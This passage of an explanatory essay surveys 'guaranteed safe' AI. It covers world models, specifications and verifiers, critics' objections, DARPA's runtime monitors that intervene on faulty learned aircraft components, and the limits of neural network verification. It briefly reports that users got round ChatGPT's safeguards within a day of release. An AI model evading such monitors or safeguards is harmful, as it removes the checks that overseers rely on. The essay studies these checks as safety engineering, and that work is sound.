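Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Ammann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call a system "guaranteed safe" if a verifier has produced a quantitative guarantee, based on a world model, that it meets a safety specification. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The specification should reflect levels of risk that society has chosen, ideally by public deliberation.

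ARIA's gatekeeper uses the same three parts. The framework also grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Bottom of the scale | An intermediate level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
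| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for failures | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof people can read |

On these scales, software is an unusually easy case. seL4's proof needs almost no model of the world beyond its assumptions about hardware. A grid controller needs a model of demand, weather and equipment, and people's behaviour affects all three. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

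AI has made proofs much easier to write since 2024, so the verifier is now a smaller obstacle. AI can also help to draft a world model, but no proof checker can establish whether that model matches a real setting such as a hospital.

The case for trying anyway is that testing misses too much. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridges show that a model of the physical world can be good enough to rely on. But engineers can add spare strength to a bridge fairly cheaply, and the bridge has to withstand wind, not an attacker looking for its weakest point.

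### The critics and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that using a world model leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and that time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

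Hatfield-Dodds's main example was a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists do not know nearly enough for that. Supporters have given two different replies:

- Ammann would check whether any protein that a sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell, and refuse the sequence if so. This avoids simulating a whole body, but would also block some useful gene therapies.
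- Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences. The machine would then need a proof only that it makes nothing else.

Omohundro's version is more practical because it requires a proof about software rather than biology. The proof would guarantee that the machine obeys the list, and the board would remain responsible for whether the list is safe.

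Ammann argues that a model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if it cannot predict the temperature itself. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. The insulin model that allows for up to 10% fever days is one, provided that no outbreak pushes the share above 10%.

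In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative, and called the whole approach "vaporware". Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome a demonstration that proved this criticism wrong. Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. The product phase of ARIA's track has since been cancelled, and the challenge remains unanswered for physical systems.

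Supporters want to monitor a system while it runs. Hatfield-Dodds considers this an excellent idea but also objects, less convincingly, that it is pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model has failed. In the insulin example, a monitor that counted fevers could raise the alarm early in the outbreak.

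### Assured Autonomy

DARPA had already tried monitoring in its Assured Autonomy programme, which dealt with vehicles whose software learns from data. DARPA (2020) described machine learning as inherently unpredictable and lacking the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. The programme therefore aimed for "continual assurance". *Assured Autonomy* (DOT&E, 2022), from the Pentagon's testing office, defines this as provisionally establishing that a system is safe during design, then continuing to monitor and re-evaluate it in use.

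Collins Aerospace, whose engineers had led the HACMS aircraft project, again worked on aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), an abstract of the team's talk at the HCSS conference, says that existing methods could not verify or certify learned components. This limitation essentially kept such components out of safety-critical aerospace uses, so a solution would have had an obvious market. ExecutiveBiz reported that Collins, Boeing, the University of California at Berkeley and SGT had built a toolkit called VerifAI to make aircraft safer on the ground.

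Their demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi system. The team simulated a defect in a learned component, and a separate monitor intervened to keep the system safe, according to the project's page, Assured Autonomy. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) acknowledges that the learned component "may still contain surprises". The safety argument depends on the design around that component, which limits the aircraft to safe behaviour.

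This isolation carries over from HACMS, which let attackers take over a drone's camera software but kept them away from its flight controls. However, isolation is not enough when the learned component is supposed to influence where the aircraft goes. The monitor also has to detect bad instructions, so it needs its own reliable way to determine the aircraft's position.

Another team in the programme, at Vanderbilt University, worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists trials with airport images, a driving simulator and an underwater vehicle. The university's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* set targets of very few missed faults and few false alarms. Both error rates matter to a buyer. In the case of false alarms, a monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in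 10,000 would stop an aircraft about every 17 minutes.

Those were targets, and no measured error rates for the aircraft monitor appear to be public. Simulating a defect shows that a monitor can intervene, but not how often it would miss a real fault. No later customer is publicly known.

The most likely route to customers was certification. Collins linked its design to ASTM F3269-17, a standard for keeping unmanned aircraft within safe limits when they contain complex functions. The aim was to develop the standard until the US aviation regulator would accept monitors built to it as sufficient. Aircraft makers would then have a reason to buy monitors even though nobody could verify the networks in their aircraft.

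### How much of a neural network tools can verify

Researchers have also tried to verify the networks themselves. They compare their tools in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe as a test of scalability and speed. A network's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems, including these:

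| Network's task | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change how the network classifies it |
| Advise pilots how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice is suitable for given ranges of positions and speeds |
| Recognise images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
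| Predict power flows on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | Small changes in demand do not lead to serious breaches of limits such as voltage |
| Recognise images with VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

The tools attempted problems on every network in the table but did not necessarily solve them all. Vanderbilt had hoped to verify networks as large as VGG-16 in under an hour, and VGG-16 was still the largest network in the 2025 competition. The properties are also narrow. For example, a proof that small changes to one photograph of a stop sign do not alter the network's label for it does not cover other photographs.

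Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, are especially hard to verify. For the proposed transformer problem, researchers cut the networks to two or three layers, and these small networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A model with a few billion parameters, which Hatfield-Dodds considers very small by current standards, is tens of thousands of times larger than these networks. Ammann largely agrees that nobody can verify such models. The guaranteed-safe approach avoids this difficulty by checking what a large model produces, such as a small controller, instead of the model itself.

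Errors in a world model can also affect proofs about neural networks. One competition problem concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list every image the camera might capture, so the researchers added a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and two allow for changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the second network can generate from the permitted numbers, but the real camera might capture an image outside that set, such as one with glare from a wet taxiway.

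A separate competition tests networks together with the machines they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 problems in which equations specify exactly how the machine behaves. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the car in front brakes. A tool called CORA calculated every state the two cars could reach in the next five seconds and proved, in about three seconds of computing, that they would stay a safe distance apart.

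Several problems have more than one version, so CORA was tested on 23 in total. It verified 14, found violations in seven and could not decide two. One undecided case was a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds. The spacecraft's simulated paths looked stable, but CORA's estimate of where it might go grew too large to be useful. CORA verified a pole balanced on a cart only after its users narrowed the range of each of four starting conditions to 40% of the original. That leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original combinations.

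In a more encouraging test, a robot had to avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to cope with uncertainty. Engineers can therefore prove useful properties of small learned controllers over short periods, especially if they train the controllers with verification in mind. The guarantees hold only where the equations describe the physical system accurately.

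### Specialised products and general models

Guaranteed AI would have to be cheap as well as safe to compete with general models. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its costs fall with repeated use, because developers can reuse a specification but must test every new system afresh. Suppose a grid's world model and specification cost £2m, and checking each new controller against them costs £50,000. If thorough testing costs £300,000 per controller, the two methods cost the same in total for eight controllers, and proof is cheaper for any larger number.

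The saving applies only within one industry. A hospital can use the same proof checker as the grid operator but needs its own world model and specification. Entering 20 industries at £2m each would cost £40m before anyone checked a controller, whereas a general model can start work in all of them with much less preparation. seL4 is a misleading precedent here because many industries can use the same kernel.

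Ammann answers that many narrow products from one shared process could add up to something fairly general. The best candidates are industries that scientists understand well, such as electricity and supply chains. Ammann says there are "more than you might think at first sight", but rules out chatbots because natural language is too open-ended to specify. A commenter who had studied program synthesis asked for an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. The premise that it can compete with general models depends on that fraction.

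Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a tool that only answers questions would soon function as an agent, because a user could repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry that out. These objections matter less to a grid operator, which needs one job done reliably and doesn't need a general-purpose system, but they count heavily against the idea that specialised products could replace general models.

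Since dropping its plan to train specialised AI, ARIA seems to expect general models to incorporate the tools. A grid operator might then ask a general model for a controller and a certificate, and check the certificate with free software. A specialist supplier could then no longer charge much for finding proofs, but might still sell an audited model of the grid, because the AI company would lack the operator's data and experience.

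This arrangement would make customers more dependent on general models. Ammann lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If an AI were unreliable, a proof checker would catch its false proofs, but people would have to catch any mistakes in the world model it had helped to write.

Security software could still help ARIA reach customers with physical systems. In an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for some data that once travelled on dedicated wires. The buyers would be organisations that might later want a certified controller. The firewall would not need a model of electricity demand. An operator that bought one would gain practice in reading specifications and checking proofs, but would still need the world model for a controller.

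Max Tegmark, another co-author of the framework, argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to have artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Such a law would take AI without guarantees off the market, so guaranteed AI would not have to match it on price or ability. To show that such limits were feasible, Tegmark described an automated method that turned what a small network had learned into ordinary code. Researchers then proved that the code could add any numbers correctly. Everyone agrees on what addition should do, but a regulator would have to specify what counts as harm for systems that advise patients or run power grids.
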